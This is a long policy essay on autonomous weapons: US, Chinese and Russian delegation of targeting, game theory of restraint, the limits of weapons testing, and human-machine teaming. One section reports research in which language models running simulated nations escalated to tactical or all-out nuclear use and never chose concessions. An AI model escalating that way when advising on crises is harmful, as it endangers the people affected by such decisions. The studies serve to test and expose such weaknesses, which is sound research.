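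Work shared Kendall's worry, but it did not change his policy. The following year he told an audience, "We are not going to design weapons that decide what target to hit" (Breaking Defense, 2017).

### Distrust of officers and distrust of machines

Robert Work expected authoritarian governments to delegate more to machines because they distrust their subordinates. But a leader who fears disobedience also has reasons to distrust machines. A drone that has lost radio contact cannot receive an order to stop, and delegation gives power to whoever writes the software. Such a leader might prefer software that lets headquarters make more decisions.

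China's purchasing requests partly support this view. China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), is preparing for what it calls "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI analyses large amounts of data to speed up decisions and make attacks more precise. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Many were for software to help commanders make decisions, which the PLA sees as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. One sought a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once from over 200 miles away. This would concentrate authority at headquarters, but the software would still have to make many small decisions because nobody can fly 80 aircraft by hand. The study mostly left out robots and autonomous vehicles, so it does not show whether the PLA prefers headquarters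 software to independent weapons.

China's leader, Xi Jinping, has given the theory an unusual test by removing many of his senior officers. Five of the six people he appointed in 2022 to the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, are gone. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) argues that Xi hopes machines will make up for the lost commanders. Lim doubts this will work. Frightened officers exaggerate how ready their units are, and software that learns from their reports will give bad advice. This problem mostly affects decision-support systems, because a weapon that recognises ships with its own sensors does not rely on officers' reports.

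The PLA's newspaper, the PLA Daily, rejects the idea that AI can replace commanders. Lim searched more than 145,000 of its articles from January 2018 to June 2026. The number stating that a human commander keeps final authority over AI-enabled operations rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Much of this increase reflects the newspaper's growing interest in AI, since the share of its AI articles making this point rose only from just under 5% to about 6%. Still, enthusiasm for AI has not displaced the principle. Lim treats the articles as evidence of the military's public commitments, not of what its officers believe.

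The principle is also looser than it sounds. A commander who orders a swarm to attack anything armoured in a certain valley has, in one sense, kept final authority. The newspaper describes commanders who delegate limited autonomy while keeping the power to intervene. China's published doctrine is therefore compatible with some autonomous weapons.

Some Chinese officers would rather delegate more to people. Since 30 July 2026 the PLA Daily has published at least four articles on giving frontline commanders more freedom to act, according to DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026). In October two authors proposed that a unit's authority should widen automatically under sudden threat and narrow again afterwards. They would keep large operations under central command, but American analysts doubt that the Communist Party will allow even this much.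 In 2015 Robert Work thought that if competition forced authoritarian armies to give their people more initiative, those armies might eventually become more democratic.

The war in Ukraine suggests that the type of government matters less than Work thought. Russia, a dictatorship, and Ukraine, a democracy, have both used drones that apparently choose their own targets, and Ukraine's Hornet may do so on a larger scale than any Russian weapon. An expert quoted by UNN says AI selects targets in practically every long-range attack on Russian supply lines that Ukraine's drone units publicise. Both armies face heavy jamming and want to hit targets far beyond the range of their radio links, so they have the same reason to delegate.

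### What China and Russia actually use

A group of Chinese theorists wrote in October 2024 that algorithms would drive future wars and uncrewed systems would be "the main fighting force", according to *China trains AI-controlled weapons with learning from hawks, coyotes*, a *Wall Street Journal* investigation published by Hindustan Times. Sunny Cheung, an analyst at the Jamestown Foundation, told the *Journal* that Chinese military writers increasingly agree that autonomous systems could outperform people on specific tactical missions.

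China has also displayed new hardware. It showed armed robot "wolves" at a parade in September 2025, and the Jiutian, a large drone designed to release swarms of smaller ones, made its first flight that December. In March 2026 state television demonstrated Atlas, a swarm system that launches drones from a ground vehicle. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang 2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that a research institute of the state-owned electronics company CETC wrote in September that China was moving from small demonstrations to "systematic deployment". CETC has an interest in saying so, though the institute also warned that hundreds of drones flying together may look impressive without being effective in combat.

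Research and purchasing requests show what the PLA would like to have. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* describes work on drone swarms that identify targets and coordinate attacks by themselves. At Beihang University, which has close ties to the military, engineers simulated a fight between five drones modelled on hawks and five modelled on doves. The hawks destroyed all the doves in 5.3 seconds. Real drones are harder to coordinate because they cannot yet see well enough to keep track of one another, according to Justin Bradley, an American aerospace engineer. Swarms therefore depend on radio signals, which an enemy can jam. Sam Bresnick, one of the researchers who collected the requests, cautions that the PLA may never acquire what it asks for.

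The clearest case of an autonomous weapon in Chinese service is the Harpy, a drone that hunts radars. Israel sold it to China, which reportedly copied it, according to Scharre's slides. China has therefore delegated some attacks for at least a decade, but only against radars, which reveal their position by emitting radio signals. It has not fought a war since the late 1970s, so there is no record of how its commanders would use a more autonomous weapon.

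For Russia there is much more evidence from combat. Its forces have put Nvidia's small Jetson Orin computers into at least four types of weapon, according to Deschide.md's *Cipuri americane NVIDIA, descoperite în rachetele și dronele rusești*: the Molniya and V2U drones, newer versions of the Shahed-136 drone, and the S-71M cruise missile. The computer alone does not show that a weapon chooses its own targets, because in some cases it only helps an operator during the last part of the flight. Ukrainian investigators consider the Molniya strikes of mid-2026 a new development, because in earlier Russian drones with AI guidance a pilot generally had to confirm the target, according to Mint's *Is Russia using Nvidia minicomputers to power AI drones?*

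Russia has removed human approval from some attacks, and China has the means to do so for at least one kind of target. There is no good evidence that either has done it across its forces, so the rival that worried Kendall, one whose robots generally attack without human approval, does not seem to exist yet.

### A game between two states

A simple game shows what determines whether a rival that delegates more would win. Two equally strong states each choose, once, whether to keep human approval for attacks or delegate the decision to machines. The numbers, invented for illustration, show how good each outcome is for one state, and the other state's payoffs mirror them.

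| One state's choice | Rival keeps approval | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep approval | 3 | 1 |
| Delegate | 4 | 2 |

If the rival keeps human approval, the state gets 4 by delegating and 3 by keeping it too. If the rival delegates, the state gets 2 by delegating and 1 by keeping approval. The state should therefore delegate no matter what it expects the rival to do. The rival reasons the same way, so both delegate and get 2, although both would have got 3 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Kendall's warning describes a situation like this, where a promise of restraint is unreliable because each side gains by breaking it.

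Now suppose that autonomous weapons are unreliable. They hit friendly troops or are wasted on decoys, so delegating while the rival keeps human approval is worth only 2.5. A state whose rival keeps approval now does better to keep it too, since mutual restraint is worth 3. But a state whose rival delegates still does better to delegate, since mutual delegation is worth 2 and keeping approval alone is worth 1. Both mutual restraint and mutual delegation are therefore stable.

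Which outcome occurs depends on trust. Let p be the probability that the rival keeps approval. Keeping approval has an expected payoff of 3p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 2p. Delegating has an expected payoff of 2.5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 0.5p. The two are equal when p is two-thirds, so a state should keep approval only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same.

In *Frank Kendall on the trouble with banning autonomous weapons*, an excerpt from his book, Kendall (2026) argues that states cannot be confident that a rival's weapons require human approval. He points out that this approval is ultimately a digital switch in the weapon system. Cheating would be "simplicity itself", he writes, because a state could secretly let the software close that switch. Inspectors would need detailed designs and very intrusive access to find out.

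His point matters much less if one more number changes. Suppose that a state which keeps approval while its rival delegates also gets 2.5, perhaps because it can fool the rival's weapons. If its rival keeps approval, a state now gets 3 by doing the same and 2.5 by delegating. If its rival delegates, it gets 2.5 by keeping approval and 2 by delegating. Each state should therefore keep approval whatever the other does, and neither has to trust or inspect the other, because a rival would do worse by cheating.

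A government can't learn through diplomacy which of these games it is in, because that depends on how well the weapons perform, with and without human approval, against an enemy trying to defeat them.

### When faster but worse decisions win

Work asked whether Terminators could win with bad decisions if they made them quickly enough. They can, but it depends on ammunition. Suppose soldiers who approve every shot fire twice a minute and choose a real target 90% of the time, while an autonomous system fires six times a minute but chooses a real target only 40% of the time. After a minute, the system has fired at 2.4 real targets on average and the soldiers at 1.8, so the system is ahead despite its worse decisions. But if each side has only six missiles, the soldiers will eventually fire at an average of 5.4 real targets and the system at only 2.4, provided the soldiers survive the three minutes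 they need to fire all six.

Cheap drones make ammunition plentiful, which favours the machine. The result also depends on what the other 3.6 shots hit, because an army can easily tolerate attacking a few decoys but not its own troops.

The gains that soldiers and companies report from Ukraine come mostly from automatic guidance after a pilot has chosen the target. An army can have all of those gains and still require a person to approve each attack. A rival that goes further gains only the additional benefit of removing that approval, and nobody has published a careful comparison of the two approaches. In Kendall's tank example, the person only had to pull the trigger. The second or so that this takes could be fatal against another tank that fires back automatically, but it would hardly matter against a supply lorry.

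The game therefore simplifies too much by treating delegation as one choice for a whole army. A state might face a prisoner's dilemma with its tanks but do better keeping human approval for its long-range drones. It could then delegate return fire without delegating the search for targets.

### Responding without copying

Even if a rival gains from delegation, the United States should not necessarily delegate too. In the original game, a state follows its rival because following has a payoff of 2 and holding back has a payoff of only 1. Anything that raises the payoff of holding back above 2 makes following a mistake, even if the rival gains a great deal against an opponent that does nothing.

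One response is to exploit the machine's weaknesses, which Selva wanted the military to study. Katola (2026) reported in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that investigators could read the recognition code of the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia. Defenders who know what a weapon looks for can disguise those things or build decoys. An army cannot learn a human pilot's judgement from wreckage. The advantage may not last, because the enemy can encrypt the next computer or retrain its software. Similarly, Probasco and colleagues mainly recommend that the United States respond to Chinese AI by hiding its forces better, deceiving Chinese sensors and making its own systems more resilient, rather than by copying China's methods.

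Jamming is a riskier response. It works well against drones that need a pilot, which is why Russia and Ukraine began to build drones that don't. A military that relies on jamming gives its rival a stronger reason to delegate, whereas decoys and camouflage give the rival a reason to keep a person who might notice the trick.

An army can also make its people faster. Two Chinese air force researchers quoted by DroneXL say that Ukrainian units using the Delta system can attack a target in their area without asking again if they already have the authority. According to the October article in the PLA Daily, troops in recent wars missed opportunities while they sought approval "level by level". Much of the delay in an attack comes from waiting for other people's approval, and an army can remove several levels of approval while still having a soldier approve the target.

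The *Wall Street Journal* reported in January 2026 that Chinese factories can produce a million or more cheap drones a year, while the United States makes tens of thousands at much higher prices. If a Chinese swarm overwhelmed an American force, this difference in production might explain the defeat better than any difference in who approves attacks. Giving American drones more authority would not close the production gap. Building many more drones might, but a force with far more drones than operators is under pressure to delegate regardless of what its rival does.

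These measures will not always be enough. Decoys do little for a ship under attack by dozens of fast missiles. The sensible response there is an automatic gun, which American policy already allows without senior review. In other cases, anyone who wants to follow a rival in delegating more to machines would have to show that cheaper responses have failed.

### Misreading a rival

A government responds to what it believes its rival is doing, and it can easily be wrong. Work, an American official, cited General Gerasimov's prediction of independent robotic units as part of his evidence about what Russia would build. In the longer version of the passage on Scharre's slides, Gerasimov went on to ask how Russia should fight under such conditions and what means it should use "against a robotized enemy", so he was at least partly worried about what Russia's opponents would build.

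Such mistakes have happened with weapons that are much easier to count. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, until satellite photographs showed that the Soviets had very few long-range missiles. No satellite can photograph the setting that decides whether a drone waits for approval, and even the wreckage may not reveal it. Bondar inferred that the V2U selects its targets independently, but according to Deschide.md it has a two-way link over the mobile phone network, so an operator could in principle confirm the targets whenever the link works.

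American intentions are probably just as hard to read from Beijing. American generals often say that a human will stay in the loop, but the directive does not require it, the Pentagon does not say which autonomous weapons it has approved, and it is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command. A cautious Chinese planner could reasonably conclude that the United States has already decided to delegate. Kendall observed that cheating is easy to hide. If nobody can detect it, a state that really does keep its people in charge cannot prove its restraint or get credit for it.

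Kendall reports that representatives of several liberal democracies have publicly said their countries will pursue the technology because less principled countries will. If the other countries give the same reason, both sides could end up with weapons that neither wanted, each claiming that the other left it no choice. This can happen even in the version of the game where holding back is always better, if both governments believe they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

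### Whether this is an arms race

Many people call this competition an arms race. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, applies the idea to the current war. In his interview, Scharre described a possible "arms race in speed", in which militaries automate more than they would like because they have to keep up. Some episodes look like a race. In 2015 one American pilot set a world record by controlling 50 drones at once. A Chinese state company broke the record a year later, and the same happened in 2017.

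Others object to calling this an arms race. Heather Roff, a political scientist, argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2019 that AI is a broad set of techniques, not a weapon, and that talk of a race could itself make countries more hostile. Scharre also rejected the term for military AI as a whole in a 2021 essay, *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, partly because AI spending was too small a share of defence budgets to qualify. He still thought competition could push militaries to field unsafe systems.

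The objection about spending has weakened. The Pentagon's 2027 request for its autonomous warfare group equals nearly 5% of the House's defence bill, though Congress may not fund all of it.

Roff's objection has held up better, because "race" does not specify what the competitors want more of. The United States and China are clearly competing to build more drones and better software, but it is much less clear that they are competing to remove human approval, which a country could keep while leading in both. In Ukraine, the closest thing to a race has been between jammers and drones, and delegation increased because it was one way around the jammers, as was fibre-optic cable.

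Scharre also pointed out that, in most past changes in warfare, finding the best use for a technology mattered more than having it first. Armies had to work out what to do with tanks and aircraft, for example. If the same is true of autonomous weapons, a rival that removes human approval early will not necessarily be ahead, and its opponents can learn from its mistakes before deciding whether to follow.

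## How much testing can show

A military can learn from a rival's failures in battle, but it would rather find its own weapons' faults in tests. Directive 3000.09 requires realistic tests before an autonomous weapon enters service. How far a good result justifies trusting the weapon with a decision depends on what the testers measured and how closely the test resembled actual combat.

### Reliability and predictability

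Reliability is how often a system does what its makers intended. Predictability is whether its users can foresee what it will do and what effects it will have where they use it. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, treats reliability as the narrower idea and points out that a system can have either without the other.

A drone that hunts radars might hit an active radar 99 times out of 100. That makes it reliable, but the people who launch it may not know which radar it will find or who will be standing next to it. An old artillery shell whose fuse fails one time in five is unreliable, but the gunners know it will either explode roughly where they aimed or lie there as a dud. If they fire three and the failures are unrelated, all three will fail less than 1% of the time. Commanders can plan more easily around a weapon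 that often fails in a familiar way than around one that nearly always works but has effects they cannot foresee.

Selva judged weapons by their predictability, but a score from a test range mostly measures reliability. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, adds that a military AI should do what people expect for reasons they can understand. Someone who knows why a system succeeded can judge whether it will succeed somewhere else.

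### What a clean record proves

Suppose a drone fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Testers therefore need about 3,000 trials without a failure to support a claim of 1 in 1,000, and about 30,000 for 1 in 10,000. At ten trials a day, 30,000 would take more than eight years. If one trial fails, the 3 rises to about 4.7, and testers need about 4,700 trials in total to support the 1-in-1,000 claim.

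Small tests prove very little. In the Ukrainian trial of September 2026, a drone could pass by hitting a vehicle twice. The approximation is inaccurate for so few attempts, but by the exact formula, a drone that hit on both of two attempts could still miss as much as 78% of the time.

Whether a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is good enough depends on how often the military uses the weapon and what happens when it fails. An army that makes 100,000 attacks a year at that rate should expect about 100 failures, which would be a scandal if they were attacks on the wrong vehicles but would hardly matter if they only wasted drones.

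### Why war breaks the assumptions

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent and that the drone will be used in the conditions it was tested in. A drone's 3,000 clean trials over a desert in spring show little about how it will behave over a town in the snow. The trials may not be independent either. If testers made 100 flights on each of 30 days, and failures depend mainly on that day's weather and light, they effectively have 30 independent trials, and the drone could still fail on up to 10% of days.

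In *Autonomy and the Future Force*, Andrew Massie (2016), a Royal Air Force officer, proposed judging tasks by how much their surroundings vary. He observed that people trust an airliner's autopilot during cruise because it works reliably. He argued that planners should treat a thinking opponent as the normal case in combat.

An opponent is harder to test for than bad weather because it can look for failures. If a certain pattern of camouflage netting made a drone mistake an ambulance for a missile launcher, and that pattern appeared by chance in 1 trial out of 10,000, a run of 3,000 trials would miss it about 74% of the time. An enemy who discovered the pattern could then put it up every day and cause the failure at will. The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) noted that commercial autonomous systems had not yet faced anyone determined to defeat them, so their good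 safety records are weak evidence about the safety of autonomous weapons.

Breaking Defense's *War Without Fear* (2017) asked whether a military that tests its AI until it behaves predictably also makes it easier for opponents to predict. To some extent it does, but commanders mainly need to know that a weapon will stay within the limits they set. Within those limits, its designers can let the route and timing vary at random.

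Updates cause a different problem, because a clean test record applies only to the version tested. Retraining a recognition program to spot a new lorry can make it misclassify vehicles it used to get right. If engineers retrain it every few weeks, testers cannot repeat 3,000 live trials each time.

Identical copies also tend to fail together. A hundred gunners who each misidentify 1% of vehicles will probably err at different times and about different vehicles, but a hundred drones running the same software may all misidentify the same vehicle in the same light. Even with the same average error rate, the drones could work perfectly for months and then destroy a whole friendly column in an afternoon. Sending three identical drones does not help if one decoy fools them all, whereas firing three shells guarded against duds because the duds were unrelated.

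### Software that learns

Programmed software is easier to test than a neural network because engineers can read its rules. If a ship's gun fires only at objects above a certain speed, testers can try objects just below and just above that speed, and have good reason to expect the gun to behave consistently at other speeds. A neural network has no such rule for what a launcher looks like. It has a very large number of numerical settings, which were adjusted in training until the network gave the right answers for its examples, so recognizing a launcher in two similar pictures does not guarantee that it will recognize one in a third.

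The US Air Force trained an experimental target-recognition program on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then gave the program data from another sensor that looked almost straight down at several missiles. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021) quotes Major General Daniel Simpson as saying that the program was right perhaps 25% of the time, although its own estimate of its accuracy was 90%.

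The misplaced confidence is the more worrying result, because an obvious safeguard, referring uncertain cases to a person, would seldom have been triggered. Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm, and more varied pictures would probably have helped. The test is five years old and involved one experimental program, so its 25% is not a measure of current systems' accuracy. But suitable pictures are still scarce. A company building self-driving cars can photograph as many pedestrians as it likes, whereas an air force has few pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles from every angle. Researchers fill the gap with artificial images, and then have to show that these resemble real missiles.

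The Defense Science Board was mainly concerned with a harder case, software that continues to learn after it enters service. Although the board wanted the Pentagon to adopt autonomy faster, it called the existing testing methods "inadequate" for such software. The software changes as it takes in data, nobody can test it exhaustively, and often there is no single correct answer to check its output against. The military can avoid part of this problem by freezing the software before fielding it, but then the weapon cannot adapt during a mission.

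The board recommended testing systems throughout their lives, including under the jamming and cyberattacks expected from an enemy. Simulations would run thousands of cases, and live trials would check the simulated results for the most extreme ones. The board suggested practising on supply software first, since an experienced logistician can quickly judge whether a delivery plan is good. It also described giving a robot a small onboard simulator that would try out each command and block any that broke a set of rules.

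Simulation largely solves the problem of running enough trials, because a computer can run 30,000 of them far more cheaply than a test range can. But the designers build the simulated world, so it won't include any trick they didn't think of.

Using machines in groups adds to what must be tested. The board warned that even systems that do not learn can behave in unplanned ways together, and that an enemy might provoke this on purpose. In May 2017, Work raised the same worry, saying the Pentagon had never had enough narrow AI systems, programs that each do one job, working together across a network to see how they would interact. His answer was operational testing, "where you convince yourself that the machines will do exactly what you expect". Twenty systems form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so testers can try only some of the combinations. They also do not have the enemy's systems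 to test, and Work expected many of an opponent's advances to stay hidden until the fighting started. This limits what testing can do about escalation between the two sides' machines.

### Language models in simulated crises

Some researchers have tested how AI handles decisions much larger than a single attack by putting large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in charge of countries in simulated crises. No government is known to have given a model such authority, but models may help prepare the assessments and options that leaders see.

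In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had models play invented nations and found that most escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive. In 2025, Payne and Alloui-Cros studied nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas and found that OpenAI's models stayed cooperative even when opponents exploited them.

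*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) then tested three models in a simulated nuclear crisis. Each pair played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced an intention, which they did not have to follow, and chose their actions simultaneously. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

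| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached strategic nuclear threats | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice through a rule that imitated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's action with a more extreme one. Both times, GPT-5.2 had already chosen very aggressive actions. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

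Claude's record of no all-out war offers limited reassurance because each model appeared only 14 times, counting both sides when it played itself. Even if those appearances were independent, zero in 14 would be compatible with a true rate of up to 19%.

GPT-5.2 shows how a test record can mislead. In games with no deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons only 17% of the time. In games with a deadline, it used them every time. Twice, Gemini cited its opponent's record of restraint and predicted more of the same just before GPT-5.2 launched a devastating nuclear attack. A tester who had run only the games without a deadline would have made the same mistake. (The deadlines came with different scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate their effect from that of the story.)

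In August, a much larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), put 9,514 questions to eight models five times each, which produced about 380,000 answers. About half of the underlying scenarios concerned escalation and offered five choices, from no escalation to nuclear use. Models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in between 8% of answers (ERNIE) and 23% (GLM); both of those models are Chinese. Every model chose actual nuclear use less than 2% of the time.

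The models gave the same answer in all five runs to only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Some variation was expected, because the researchers used a setting that allows some randomness. Gemini was the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often, so consistency did not guarantee restraint. The answers also varied with the country being advised. Nuclear options made up 31% of the advice to North Korea and 10% of the advice to the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines.

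Both studies tested GPT-5.2. It used nuclear weapons in 64% of Payne's games but chose them in under 2% of its answers to the questionnaire. Part of the gap arises because a game lasts about 16 turns, and a 2% chance per turn adds up to about 28% over a game. The rest presumably comes from the format, since Payne's games were long contests against an opponent and the questionnaire consisted of single questions. Someone who saw only the game results would form a very different opinion of the model from someone who saw only the questionnaire results.

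Neither study shows what a model would do in a real crisis. Payne's games rewarded winning territory, and no real lives were at stake. The questionnaire did not let a model ask for more information or consult an ally, and the researchers collected no human answers for comparison. A simulation leaves out what a president would do with the advice. The 3/n rule cannot turn the results into a failure rate, because nobody can say which answers were wrong. Simulations are better at exposing a weakness, such as GPT-5.2's response to deadlines, than at showing that a model has none.

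### The comparison with people

Armies give lieutenants platoons on much less evidence than 3,000 trials would provide, and people often fail. It would be unreasonable to demand near-perfection from a machine if the person it replaces makes more mistakes. The Defense Science Board suggested using people as the starting model for approving machines that learn, perhaps with a training history that works like a soldier's service record. Massie compared delegating to machines with the way an instructor pilot gives a student more freedom as the student gains experience.

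The reply is right about the standard, but people have an advantage that test scores don't measure. An officer who has watched a lieutenant handle ten situations can guess how the lieutenant will handle an eleventh, because the officer knows how people think and where they usually go wrong. The Air Force's program failed when the viewing angle changed, which an experienced analyst would probably have handled. Ten good results justify more trust in a person than in a machine, at least until engineers understand the machine's mistakes as well as officers understand people's.

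In a fair comparison, people and machines must judge the same cases under the same conditions, including jamming, fatigue and deception. The testers must know what each target really was. They must count attacks on the wrong target separately from failures to attack the right one, since a weapon that never fires never hits the wrong target. They must also record whether the mistakes happened one at a time or all at once.

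Testing whether a machine attacks the wrong target less often than people do also requires many cases. If people make this error in 2% of cases and a machine does so in 1%, researchers need about 2,300 cases for each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates are 0.2% and 0.1%, they need about 23,500 for each.

Combat records rarely meet these requirements. Jajcay's log of his drone team's flights shows that soldiers can collect useful data during a war, but it records hits and causes of failure, not mistaken identities. Armies also record the shots they fire more carefully than the ones they decide against, so a person's good decision to hold fire may go unrecorded. Even when a mistake is known, its cause can be hard to establish. In the war with Iran, American forces probably struck a school after missing a note that identified it as one, according to The Decoder, which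 summarises an LA Times investigation. The military was using AI to pick targets, but the investigation also found faults in its ageing target databases. Counting the strike only as a human error or only as a machine error would distort the comparison.

### The office that judges the tests

An independent Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, decides whether new weapons work. Its budget was $336.1 million in 2026, and the administration has requested $112.4 million for 2027, according to the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), the budget table for research and testing. The request would cut the office's budget by two-thirds while raising the Pentagon's total research and testing budget by 63%. The office would get about 0.2% of the amount requested for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group.

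The office had already shrunk. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut its civilian posts from 126 to 30, though the number had recovered to 45 by that September, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing or ended. The reorganisation also closed the directorate that covered emerging technologies, and by February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes being fast-tracked to the field.

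The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the changes and found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise for some programmes. Staff said one area where they lacked expertise was electronic warfare, which matters for weapons that have to work through jamming. GAO warned that faulty weapons could reach the troops but did not identify a case in which this had happened.

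Hegseth defended faster fielding by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Waiting years for a weapon also endangers soldiers, and it is reasonable to send a cheap drone to the front early if it fails by crashing in a field. The argument is much weaker for a weapon that selects its own targets, because failures that testers miss will happen near people.

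The office's duties may grow. In 2016 the Defense Science Board wanted it to lead the search for new ways to test learning software. According to Liang, the Senate's draft defence bill would have the office ensure that autonomous weapons work against "adaptive adversaries". Yet the office has no digital test data store of its own and relies on one that a contractor manages. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) raises the question of whether the Pentagon should build its own. Such a store would be a sensible place to start collecting error rates for both people and machines.

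## What a human check adds

If tests cannot show that a machine is reliable enough to decide by itself, a military can have a person check its decisions. Robert Work expected this to improve performance as well as safety. The central bet of the Third Offset was that a person and a machine working together would beat either alone. If that were generally true, the United States could keep people in charge of lethal force and fight better as a result.

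### The chess teams

Work took the idea from chess. In "freestyle" tournaments, people may use any computers they like, and players call a human-machine team a centaur. According to Defense News, Work said in London in September 2015 that such teams beat both humans and machines "70 percent of the time".

His favourite example was a 2005 chess tournament that two amateurs won with three computers. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their American ratings as 1685 and 1398, which are typical of club players. Grandmasters usually rate above 2500. HiLobrow's *Chess Match (11)* quotes an essay in which Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, concluded that "weak human + machine + better process was superior to a strong computer alone". The pair contributed little chess knowledge of their own, and by process he meant their skill at directing their computers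 to examine a position deeply.

The teams' advantage over computers playing alone depended on the measure. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a later chess program to judge the moves in the main series of eight tournaments, held from 2005 to 2008. Freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places when they were ranked against computers from the same years by how often they chose that program's preferred move. But they did slightly worse than the computers when ranked by the average size of their mistakes.

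Then chess programs improved, and in a 2017 freestyle tournament a program playing alone finished first, while the best human-machine team came third. That December, after DeepMind's AlphaZero had taught itself chess within a day, *The Age of the Centaur is Over* (2017), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, concluded that the human "now adds absolutely nothing". Strong programs still disagree with one another, so a person could usefully choose between them, but by 2024 a program was doing that too, according to the same blog's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers*.

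Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, reproduced this decline with simulated teams. They paired Maia, a program that imitates a strong amateur because it learned only from human games, with Leela, which learned by playing against itself. The team competed against a third program. When the partners agreed on a move, the team played it, and when they disagreed, a "manager" chose between their moves. The table shows the results when the partners were about equally strong, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

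| Who chose the moves | Average score per game |
|---|---|
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Team, with a very strong chess program as manager | 0.50 |
| Team, with a manager trained to learn which partner does better in which positions | 0.54 |
| Team, with a manager that could simulate the rest of the game | 0.80 |

Knowing when to trust each partner helped more than knowing chess. Shoresh and Loewenstein then replaced Leela with stronger versions. Both realistic managers still did better than Leela alone when the gap between the partners was small, but neither did when it was larger. The manager that could see ahead continued to gain from Maia's suggestions, so some of the weaker partner's suggestions were still useful, but the realistic managers could not tell which ones to take.

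Work thought war would be different from chess. In remarks printed in Breaking Defense's *Centaur Army*, he said that automated systems rely on algorithms "based on old data", while a thinking adversary keeps changing its strategy. Chess has fixed rules and hides nothing from either player, so a program that is better than people today will be better tomorrow. In war, an enemy can put a soldier and a computer in a situation that neither has seen before, and the soldier may cope better. This is a good reason to keep a person involved, but only when that person can tell that the situation is new.

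### When a person improves on the machine

Researchers have compared people, AI and the two together on many tasks besides chess. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. A g of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

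The combinations of people and AI beat people working alone by 0.64, but did worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.23. The loss was 0.27 for tasks that involved choosing between set options, as approving a target does. Robert Work was therefore right that machines help people decide, but his claim that the pair beats both the person and the machine did not hold on average.

The average conceals a large difference. When the person was better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. Two tasks from a single study illustrate this:

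| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, the person corrects it in a share *c*, and wrongly overrules it in a share *d*, the pair's accuracy is

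a + c − d

On the bird task, people corrected the machine more often than they wrongly overruled it, by 17 percentage points. On the hotel review task, they wrongly overruled it more often than they corrected it, by 4 points. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

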